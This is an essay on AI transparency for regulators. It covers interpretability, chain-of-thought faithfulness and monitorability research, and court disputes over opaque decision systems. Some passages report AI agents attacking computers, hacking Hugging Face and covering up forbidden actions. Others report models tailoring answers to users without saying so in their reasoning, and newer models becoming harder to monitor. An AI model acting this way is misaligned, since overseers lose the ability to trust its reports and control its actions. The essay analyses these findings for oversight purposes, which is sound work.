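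The essay's critics mostly doubt how much follows from it. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, which does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the top models' workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can describe, while Hilton is estimating how much anyone understands of how the model works. Similarly, an auditor might know the job titles of nine in ten employees at a bank and have almost no idea why the bank lost money last year.

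testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that such results depend on which texts the researchers use. People want to look inside models largely in order to foresee what they will do in new situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. Nor do outsiders know whether the results carry over to leading companies' models, whose designs are not public.

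### From a readable neuron to a refused loan

Suppose a bank's language model rejects an applicant, and an engineer finds that a neuron for religion was active while the model processed the application. Even if the engineer has described the neuron correctly, the finding shows only that the model registered the applicant's religion. The model would probably do so even if religion had no effect on the decision, just as it would register the applicant's name.

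The engineer can switch the neuron off and run the application again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the neuron made a difference, although the engineer should check that switching off random other neurons doesn't do the same. If the refusal stands, religion may still have mattered, because other neurons may carry the same information. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so the researchers describe facts as spread out yet readable.

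The number of neurons involved also makes these models hard to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026, on LessWrong) measured how many neurons 23 downloadable models need for each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire study. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At the largest model's rate, a 300-token refusal letter involves about 86 million activations, not counting those for reading the application.

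Most of those activations have nothing to do with the refusal. They handle grammar, spelling and the conventions of a polite letter, so an engineer with a narrow question may need to trace only a small part of the computation. But someone has to find that part and show that nothing important lies outside it. Accurate labels for the neurons are not enough, because the engineer must also trace the attention heads and explain how all these pieces combine. Even a complete account of the computation would not explain why training produced a model whose decisions depend on religion, or settle whether a bank may lawfully use such a model.

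### Why Anthropic's researchers changed priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on basic research that describes models at several levels of detail.

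Lindsey gives practical reasons for studying what happens inside models. AI systems, including Anthropic's own, have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Anthropic also wants to catch such behaviour during training and use, and to predict how its training will affect a model. Reading what models write is becoming a less dependable way to oversee them, so the team wants tools that inspect activations directly.

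Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Two of the best-placed teams have therefore stopped organising their work around full understanding. This does not prove that full understanding is impossible, but a regulator would be unwise to write rules that depend on researchers achieving it soon.

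Partial understanding already has uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. When Shone and Dunlap examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, they concluded that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A regulator who saw only the models' wrong answers could not easily have learned this.

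Another tool translates a model's internal state into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score:

scores = W × J × h

The list of numbers at some layer is h. J is the average effect, across 1,000 texts, that small changes to h have on the model's final lists for the current token and later ones. W converts a final list into scores for tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are words the model is disposed to produce at some point, even if it never does. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which the model did not write. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these concepts could make the model behave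 harmfully when it otherwise had not.

This is useful for an investigator who wants leads, but the researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete. It works with single tokens, although many concepts take several, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. They also find that the model cannot put most of its processing into words. If they are right, asking a model for its reasons can recover only a small part of what it computed, even if the answer is honest.

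### Faithfulness and monitorability

A bank that cannot inspect its model's activations can still read the model's chain of thought. That text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the decision, and monitorable if a reader, human or machine, can use it to predict or catch some behaviour. The two properties are easy to confuse.

A model's text can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, a lending model might write "unstable income" whenever a foreign address leads it to refuse an applicant. The stated reason is false, but an examiner who has noticed the pattern can use the phrase to identify the affected applicants.

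Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that the evidence for faithfulness can differ greatly from the evidence for monitorability. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a note that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. In one case, the model correctly answered that a text by Pope Urban II was about pilgrimage, but switched to an answer about trade routes when told that a "Stanford professor" favoured it.

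A second AI model, acting as a monitor, read the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and judged whether the hint had changed the result. It was right in all 22 cases, half of which were controls. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the monitor did not need the reasoning.

Li and colleagues then looked for the place inside the model where the hint took effect. They recorded activations from a run without the hint, pasted some of them into a run with it, and measured how far this restored the right answer:

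R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

The margin m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the hinted answer. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the activations are pasted in, then R is 0.5, meaning that the pasted activations undid half of the hint's effect. Seven tests of this kind failed to establish any compact mechanism. One scan gave a promising result, but stricter checks did not confirm it.

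The chain of thought mentioned the expert in 73% of the cases that Li and colleagues selected for this analysis. This does not establish that the reasoning was faithful, because a text can mention a hint without accurately describing its role in the computation. Li and colleagues conclude that a perfect score for the monitor left the question open. They do not conclude that the reasoning was unfaithful, and their methods may have missed a mechanism.

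The reverse also happens. In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked a jury of AI models to grade analyses of security flaws in computer code. Although the jury had the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, it gave exactly the right grade to only 42% of the DeepSeek model's analyses. Marking every analysis correct would have scored 53%. This result tells us little about whether the reasoning was faithful, because the jury was a poor judge of the subject. A bank's compliance team could fail in the same way.

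### How often the reasoning records an influence

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 downloadable models on questions that the user's own views should not necessarily decide. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The model also receives a clue about the user's politics, either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. The clue appears in the user's message or in the result of a tool, a program the model calls to look something up.

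The experiment used 100 scenarios, each with two opposite preferences, five types of source and five ways of delivering the clue, which makes 5,000 samples. A further 100 had no clue. One AI judge read only the final answer and decided whether it followed the preference. The same judge model separately read only the reasoning and decided whether it recorded an intention to tailor the answer. Gema and colleagues then calculated how often a model followed the preference without recording that decision:

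unrecorded rate = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If F is 50% and V is 60%, the unrecorded rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user, by 3 to 21 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. Telling models to name the source of everything they used narrowed the gap between tool and user clues in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became worse at recording clues from users.

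Reading the reasoning did not help a monitor much either. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, to score how far each answer had been tailored. In random pairs of one answer that followed the preference and one from the comparison group, the monitor gave the first a higher score 71–73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Access to the reasoning improved this by one or two percentage points when the clues came from users, but had no detectable benefit when they came from tools.

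A bank's system would often fetch an applicant's records through a tool, so the condition with the poorest record-keeping is also the most realistic. But the experiment concerned users' preferences, and lending models might behave differently. It also measured whether the text reports a decision, not whether the text caused it. A second AI judge agreed with the first on most cases and reproduced the main findings, although its rates differed.

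### Newer models and their written reasoning

Companies have good reason to keep reading chains of thought, even though they are flawed. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company said that monitoring the agents' written reasoning would probably have caught them if the monitoring had been running. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's statement in arguing that such reasoning is one of the most effective means of oversight available. They also collect evidence that it is weakening as a means of oversight.

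OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It found Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and able to complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Lindsey says Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it still found the model's reasoning legible and informative.

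When a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, the important steps must appear in the text in some form. A model that can solve the problem without writing may still give an accurate account of how it did so, but nothing guarantees that the account will include those steps. Press reports said that Astra can pass information through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

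Davies and Bearman think developers should report five kinds of information, and they compared that list with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026.

| What the developer would provide | What it would help to establish | Current disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Access for qualified outsiders to the full reasoning and relevant details of the model's design | Whether the model still needs written reasoning for hard problems | Partial at all three |
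| An average readability score from 0 to 4 | Whether a person can follow the text | Partial at all three |
| Results from several faithfulness tests, before and after the later stages of training | Whether the text reflects the computation | Partial at all three |
| The share of harmful actions that the monitoring system misses | Whether monitoring works | Partial at all three |
| Monitoring results with and without access to the reasoning | Whether the reasoning helps | Full at all three |

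The companies already publish a good deal, but they test different tasks in different ways, so outsiders cannot tell whose model is easier to monitor. For instance, Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning, while Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. Most of the results also come from developers' own private tests.

The proposal would add regular reporting on all five points and let outsiders check it. Developers would run several faithfulness tests because each catches a different failure. Planting a hint can reveal a justification the model made up afterwards. Deleting or changing steps can show whether the answer depended on them, and rewording the text can show whether the exact wording carried something a reader would miss. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test to developers so that methods can improve, but this makes companies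 harder to compare. They suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification body, repeat the comparison with deeper access.

Developers can publish a bad score without improving it. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. They mention a stricter proposal by Shah and Dragan, which would require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning does not make the model harder to monitor.

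### What a regulator can infer

To keep conclusions in line with the evidence, Li and colleagues suggest that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should state which property they mean, what material they examined, and which links between the computation, the text, the answer and the monitor they tested or only assumed. They apply this to a university that wants to check whether an AI tutor gives in to false claims of authority. Their own experiment would justify using the monitor to flag answers swayed by such claims in similar cases, but not presenting the chain of thought to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

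An examiner at a financial regulator can reason in the same way. If a lending model's chain of thought gives an applicant's religion as the reason for a refusal, the examiner has a strong reason to investigate, whether or not the statement is faithful. A chain of thought that never mentions religion is very little evidence that religion played no part. In the loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 seldom cited an applicant's religion even when it had changed the decision, so a bank can't prove that it lends fairly by producing thousands of chains of thought that don't mention religion.

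An examiner should no longer accept the claim that nobody can see anything inside a language model, because researchers can identify what many neurons respond to and test whether switching them off changes a decision. The examiner also should not accept a developer's claim to have explained its model just because it has labelled neurons. If the bank rents a model whose parameters are secret, only the developer or someone it gives access to can run these tests, so the examiner may have to question a company that the regulator does not supervise.

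A monitoring score applies only to the model version, kind of task and monitor that were tested. If a bank validated its monitor on GPT-5.6 Sol and then switched to GPT-6 Astra, the examiner should ask for new results instead of relying on the old ones.

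## How much of the missing information is withheld?

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model reaches a decision, but the best-known disputes over unexplained decisions mostly involved older, simpler systems. In each of the five cases below, officials or companies acted on results that the affected people could not check, and somebody already had much of the missing information.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

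In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. It compared the income claimants reported with the income their employers reported and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Employers reported wages quarterly, and MiDAS could spread them evenly across the quarter's 13 weeks. For example, a worker might earn $6,500 in January and February, lose their job and truthfully claim benefits for March. If MiDAS spread those wages over the whole quarter, the worker would seem to have hidden $500 of income in each week of March.

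MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. If the person did not reply within ten days, the system could automatically make a finding of fraud and bill them for the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. The agency could collect these debts from wages and tax refunds. Many people first learned of the accusation when the agency took their money, after the deadline for an appeal had passed.

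Over almost two years, the system made about 40,000 fraud findings with no human involvement. A later state review found that 85% of them were wrong. Staff had taken part in about 22,600 more, of which 44% were wrong, bringing the total to roughly 44,000 wrong findings. The state repaid about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to a further $20 million settlement.

Complexity explains none of this, because MiDAS applied rules that people had written, and the agency and its contractors could have read them. The agency could also have learned how often the findings were wrong by having staff review a sample of files.

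### Trade secrets in a school district and a courtroom

Houston's school district scored teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model estimates how much a teacher's pupils improved compared with what their earlier test results predicted. The district employed about 12,000 teachers, but the model covered only those whose subjects had suitable tests. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissal, though it is unclear how many teachers lost their jobs because of them.

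SAS treated its software as a trade secret. The district did not have the source code and did not check the scores. The teachers' expert got limited access to the code during a lawsuit but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it could not correct a mistake in one score without paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score.

In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' main claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets, reasoning that if a public body bases dismissals on an algorithm too secret for a fair procedure, the remedy is to stop the policy. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

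Judges in Wisconsin took a more lenient view in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge saw that COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, had rated him high-risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, refused to disclose how the tool weighted its factors.

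The secret was fairly small. Northpointe's own guide gives the form of the score for violent reoffending:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of non-compliance

This is much like our bank's points table. The guide leaves out only the weights, w₁ to w₅, so Loomis could check the facts about himself but could not redo the sum.

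Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check his answers to the questionnaire, and that the trial judge would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. It also required that judges who receive a COMPAS score get a written warning about its limits, including the secrecy of the weights. The warning may make judges more cautious, but it doesn't help them find out whether a particular score is unreliable. COMPAS, Northpointe's tool, had scored more than a million people since 1998.

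### Screening people without telling them

The Dutch government's fraud-detection system, SyRI, could combine 17 categories of personal data, including taxes, debts, benefits and housing, to flag addresses for investigation. It covered whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones, in a handful of cities. The government did not have to tell residents that it had screened or flagged them, so the total number of residents screened or flagged is not publicly known. It refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators because people might adjust their behaviour to avoid detection.

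Campaigners sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had said that the system did not learn from data by itself, but the judges said they could not check this because the government had not given them the information. Unlike the Wisconsin court, they counted the lack of evidence against the system. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

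A US case over medical care is still in the courts. UnitedHealth, an insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes how the company called it a "care-support tool", while the health news site STAT found that managers had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of its predictions. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. The rise alone does not prove that the tool caused the denials.

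According to the lawsuit, patients won about nine in ten appeals, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to at most 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that 90% of all denials were wrong. But a company that loses nine in ten appeals has good reason to recheck the denials nobody appealed.

UnitedHealth spent years trying to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026 a federal court ordered it to hand over policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents about its internal AI review board. The order did not require the company to publish source code, nor did it decide whether its coverage denials were lawful. As Cofone points out, the company could have disclosed its denial and reversal rates at any time without revealing how the tool worked.

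### Secrecy, bad data or missing appeals?

| System | Could an expert with full access have explained it? | Who had the missing information? | Main source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Yes, it followed written rules | The agency and its contractors | A faulty rule, no human check and notices that people did not see |
| EVAAS | Largely, with the software and pupils' records | SAS, but not the district | No way to check or correct a score |
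| COMPAS | Yes, at least for the violence score | Northpointe | Unproven, since the judge would have given the same sentence |
| SyRI | Probably, if the government described it correctly | The government | Intrusion into private life without notice or an independent check |
| nH Predict | Unclear, because its design is not public | UnitedHealth | Allegedly, wrongful denials that few patients appealed |

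At least three of the five systems were simple enough for an expert to explain. None of the disputes depended on the kind of computation that interpretability researchers struggle with. Even for nH Predict, the least understood system, the most damaging evidence came from counting denials and appeals.

But secrecy was seldom the whole cause of the harm. If Michigan had published every rule in MiDAS, a claimant who never saw the questionnaire would still have received a penalty. Publication might still have helped, because a lawyer or journalist could have spotted the rule that spread wages over the quarter. UnitedHealth's patients had a right to appeal, and it seems to have worked well for the few who used it. So ordering disclosure is often not enough. Somebody also has to examine the information, have the power to correct decisions, and reach the people who did not complain.

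These cases don't show what share of missing information is withheld in general. People tend to win lawsuits when the evidence exists and a court can force somebody to produce it. A patient or applicant with a dispute over a neural network may never obtain such evidence. Most of the systems in these cases also predate the language models now in use.

### Why decision-makers prefer secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* that decision-makers have predictable reasons to keep too much secret. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, who cannot see everything the agent does. For example, a homeowner who pays a builder by the hour can't easily tell whether the work needed all those hours. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the bodies that build and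 use decision systems as the agents.

The trouble starts with the design, because almost every system relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the decision-maker wants to know. An insurer wants to know how much care a patient needs, and may use the length of earlier patients' stays as a proxy. A better proxy costs the insurer money, while most of the harm from a bad one falls on patients. Decision-makers may also work hardest on the mistakes that other people notice. A police force will complain to its supplier if software misses a crime, but it hears much less from people whom the software wrongly flags.

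The same incentives discourage disclosure. A company that publishes its error rates risks lawsuits, bad press and the expense of improving its system, while most of the benefits go to other people. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a company with this much to gain from secrecy should not decide for itself whether to disclose, though they do not conclude that companies asking for secrecy are lying.

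A benefits agency is more naturally called an agent of the public than a bank is. Cofone and Strandburg reason that discrimination law and consumer law give private firms duties to the public. But having to obey a law does not make a bank the public's agent, just as a speed limit does not make every driver one, and a bank's managers work mainly for its owners. The argument applies to any bank that knows more than its regulator and has an interest in keeping things that way, whether or not it is called an agent of the public. This is why Bordt and colleagues distrusted explanations that a lender chooses for itself.

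### The case for secrecy

Some systems stop working once people know the rules. If a tax authority announced that it audits everyone who claims more than £10,000 in expenses, dishonest taxpayers would claim £9,999. Honest taxpayers would then have to make up the lost revenue or face more audits. Criminals who test a bank's fraud filter adapt much faster than ordinary applicants, so a bank may need to change its rules every week even if it keeps them secret.

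Cofone and Strandburg call this gaming, and argue that disclosure seriously encourages it only when four conditions all hold. The proxy must be loose enough to leave room for manipulation. People must be able to change the characteristic, and the result they want must be worth the effort and expense of changing it. The change must also not make them more deserving of that result.

Our applicant cannot game most of what a lender cares about. They could not easily erase a real debt collection account, and if they learned that paying bills on time raises the score and then paid on time for three years, they would be a better borrower. But suppose the classifier found that people who apply in the morning repay more often than people who apply at midnight. Anyone could choose to apply in the morning, so publishing that pattern would quickly make it useless for predicting repayment. The bank could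 keep it secret and still disclose its error rates, its data sources and the role of debt collection accounts.

A good proxy is usually hard to game, because people can rarely fake it without doing the real thing. An employer looking for commitment to charity work could require five years of regular volunteering, and few people would volunteer that long just to mislead the employer. Cofone and Strandburg give a gang's hideout as an exception. Going in and out is excellent evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves. They accept that a secret, gameable proxy is sometimes the best that society can afford. The tax audit and part of SyRI may be such cases, though the Dutch government could still have let an independent body examine SyRI's model.

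Disclosure can also weaken security. An attacker with a copy of a fraud filter can try millions of transactions in private until one gets through. Publishing the details of the filters that stop a language model from helping with weapons may help people get around them. The risk is greatest when a company releases the model itself or its exact rules. Publishing how often the filter fails is much less risky, although even that could help attackers decide where to concentrate.

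Privacy can also conflict with checking. To recalculate one Houston teacher's score, an expert needs the test results of many children who have no part in the dispute. In a class of 12, children may still be identifiable after their names are removed. Statistics about small groups can also reveal information about individuals, for instance if a bank publishes the refusal rate for a village where only two people applied. Researchers can often avoid this by combining small groups or working inside a secure facility, but somebody has to pay for the facility and control who enters.

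Secrecy can also give companies a reason to invest. A lender may not spend £20 million finding a better way to predict repayment if a rival can copy it for nothing, and applicants whom the old method wrongly refuses will then lose out. Cofone and Strandburg give this argument weight for good systems in competitive markets, but find it weaker when a government commissions a custom-made system, since the contract already pays for the development. The supplier has a better argument for secrecy if a public body buys a ready-made product, as Houston did.

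Trade secret protection is normally limited because a competitor may lawfully buy a product and take it apart, or invent the same thing independently. This is hard with a decision system because its results are scattered among thousands of people and often only the deployer knows how the decisions turned out. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the company needs to recover its investment. Customers also struggle to judge the quality of such systems even after using them, so a supplier may profit from keeping a bad one secret.

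### Graded disclosure and the burden of proof

Most of these concerns are about particular recipients. Applicants might game a rule, and competitors might copy a method, but neither problem arises if only a regulator sees the details. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want disclosure to depend on who receives it. The public would get approval and refusal rates for different groups, along with an error profile, which describes the kinds of mistakes the system makes and whom they affect. Auditors could examine code under a confidentiality agreement, and a court could restrict evidence to the lawyers and experts in a case.

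These intermediaries have their own interests and limits. An auditor who depends on the audited company for next year's contract may not examine it closely, and a regulator may lack staff who understand both lending and statistics. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge the problem and suggest paying attention to how auditors are funded.

An error profile matters because an average can hide large differences between groups. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a system that is wrong in 10% of cases overall, but in only 3% for one group and 35% for another. This can happen if the second group makes up about 22% of cases. A company could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy even though its system was wrong more than a third of the time for the second group.

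Under their proposal, such a gap would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, so the company would have to justify the gap or reveal more about the design, in stages if necessary. Lopsided errors would have the same effect, for example if a system often refused people who qualified but rarely accepted people who did not. Some lopsidedness is reasonable, since wrongly denying food aid to a hungry family probably does more harm than wrongly granting it to a family that could manage. But the agency would have to make that argument openly. Having no error figures would also count against a company, and regulators might stop it from using the system until it produced some.

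A gap in error rates is weaker evidence of a problem than Cofone and Strandburg suggest when they call it highly suggestive of one. They mention that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both. Both statements can be true. Suppose that in every group, 60% of people labeled high-risk reoffend, and 20% of people labeled low-risk do. In a group of 1,000 with 600 people labeled high-risk, 560 people do not reoffend, and 240 of those (43%) were labeled high-risk. In another group of 1,000 with only 300 labeled high-risk, 680 do not reoffend, and 120 of those (18%) were labeled high-risk. The error rates differ greatly even though the label is equally reliable in both groups.

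This means that a gap can appear even when the developer has not been negligent or self-interested. That does not make the gap acceptable, since better data might sort the first group more accurately, and arrests may be a biased measure of who reoffends. The presumption is useful as long as companies have a real chance to rebut it.

Some errors are also hard to count. A bank sees whether the people it accepted repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. It could have experts review a sample of refusals, or lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally turn down, though it would lose money on some of them. Where none of this is feasible, Cofone and Strandburg would use approval rates by group instead. These rates are easy to produce but harder to interpret, because the groups may differ in income or debt.

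### Anthropic's redactions

AI companies also withhold evidence about their own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

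Anthropic gave METR a lot of access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the amount of computing power used for each kind of training, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether AI R&D is likely to keep accelerating.

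Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If rapid progress is dangerous, keeping this information from competitors serves the public interest. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more for any given passage.

The arrangement is still much better than Houston's, where the district relied on scores that nobody outside SAS had checked. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them. It could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence it could not discuss, but they know where they are relying on it.

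Some of what Anthropic left out of an earlier report is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the company's August risk report with the private version that METR read. The public version described the effect of AI on Anthropic's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that a factor above 2 was plausible. That last admission seems unlikely to help a rival train a better model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

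A committee of the UK's House of Commons then asked for the full assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the case against publication did not apply to confidential disclosure to Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

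Byrne makes the same distinction as Cofone and Strandburg, and White's letter did not address it. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and that MPs may not be able to interpret data about model training. One answer would be to let a technical body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, read the material and advise the committee. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had already listed gaps in UK regulation, including the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

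### Testing a claim that information is unavailable

When a company or agency says it cannot supply information, a policymaker can ask whether anyone has it, whether someone could produce it and at what cost, and who could safely see it.

The body that receives the request may not have the information. Houston's school district could not have handed over the EVAAS code, but its supplier, SAS, could have. An official should therefore ask the supplier and any contractors as well as the deployer, and get the answers in writing. Deployers can avoid much of this difficulty by securing a right to see test results and records before they sign a contract.

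If nobody has the information, the next step is to work out whether anyone could create it. This often depends on how the official words the request. A bank may be unable to fully explain why it refused our applicant, but it can test whether religion changes its decisions. A company that answers "it's too complex" should have to say which request it cannot meet.

The cost may be lower than it sounds. If Michigan had picked 400 MiDAS findings at random and had staff spend two hours on each, the review would have taken 800 hours, or about five months for one person. If the true error rate was 85%, the sample estimate would probably have been within 3.5 percentage points of it. Five months' pay is very little when tens of thousands of people face heavy penalties. Rebuilding a whole system to answer one complaint would be harder to justify, and a small charity should not have to meet the same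 demands as a national insurer. The official should also weigh the risks of gaming, lost privacy and weaker incentives to invest, but ask the company to show how this particular disclosure would cause them.

A good reason to keep information from the public may not justify keeping it from everyone. For each missing item, the official can look for the smallest group that could make proper use of it, such as the applicant, an auditor, a regulator or a judge. The EU's highest court took a similar approach to trade secrets in its 2025 ruling on the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet. If the information exists and a suitable recipient could handle it safely at a reasonable cost, the official should record it as withheld, even if the company calls its system a black box.

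## What is lost if only understandable models are allowed?

A legislature could avoid many of these disputes by letting banks, hospitals and courts use only interpretable models. Our applicant could then check the refusal against the model itself, as with the points table, and nobody would need a post-hoc explanation. Critics usually object that simple models predict less well, so such a law would lead to more bad loans, missed illnesses and unjustified refusals. Whether simple models do predict less well depends heavily on the task.

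### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to become easier to understand. Many researchers assume this trade-off is inevitable, and the paper reproduces a chart of it from DARPA, a US military research agency. The chart has no units on either axis and no data behind it. After working on criminal justice, healthcare, power grids and credit, Rudin had yet to find a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box.

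The argument applies mainly to structured data whose features have a clear meaning, such as age or the number of missed payments. A bank with records of 50,000 past loans can't reliably tell which of two models is better if they differ on only a few of them. Many models may perform about as well as the best one. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a model that a person can follow. Rudin suspects that such a model often exists, but there is no guarantee of one for any particular dataset.

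Finding the simple model can also be hard. One method searches for the rules that minimise

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of cases. On arrest records from Broward County, Florida, this kind of search produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate on these records as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. A longer questionnaire also leaves more room for mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

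Some of the equally good models might approve our applicant's loan, though. A bank that picks an interpretable one can show exactly why it refused, but it can't claim that refusal was the only decision the data supported. Rudin sees an advantage in having many models, since experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them, but a bank could just as easily choose the one that suits its own interests.

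### Credit and health records

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and several colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin says black boxes were no more accurate on FICO's data.

A recent health study, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had already had a heart attack. It compared ten models by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who hasn't. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

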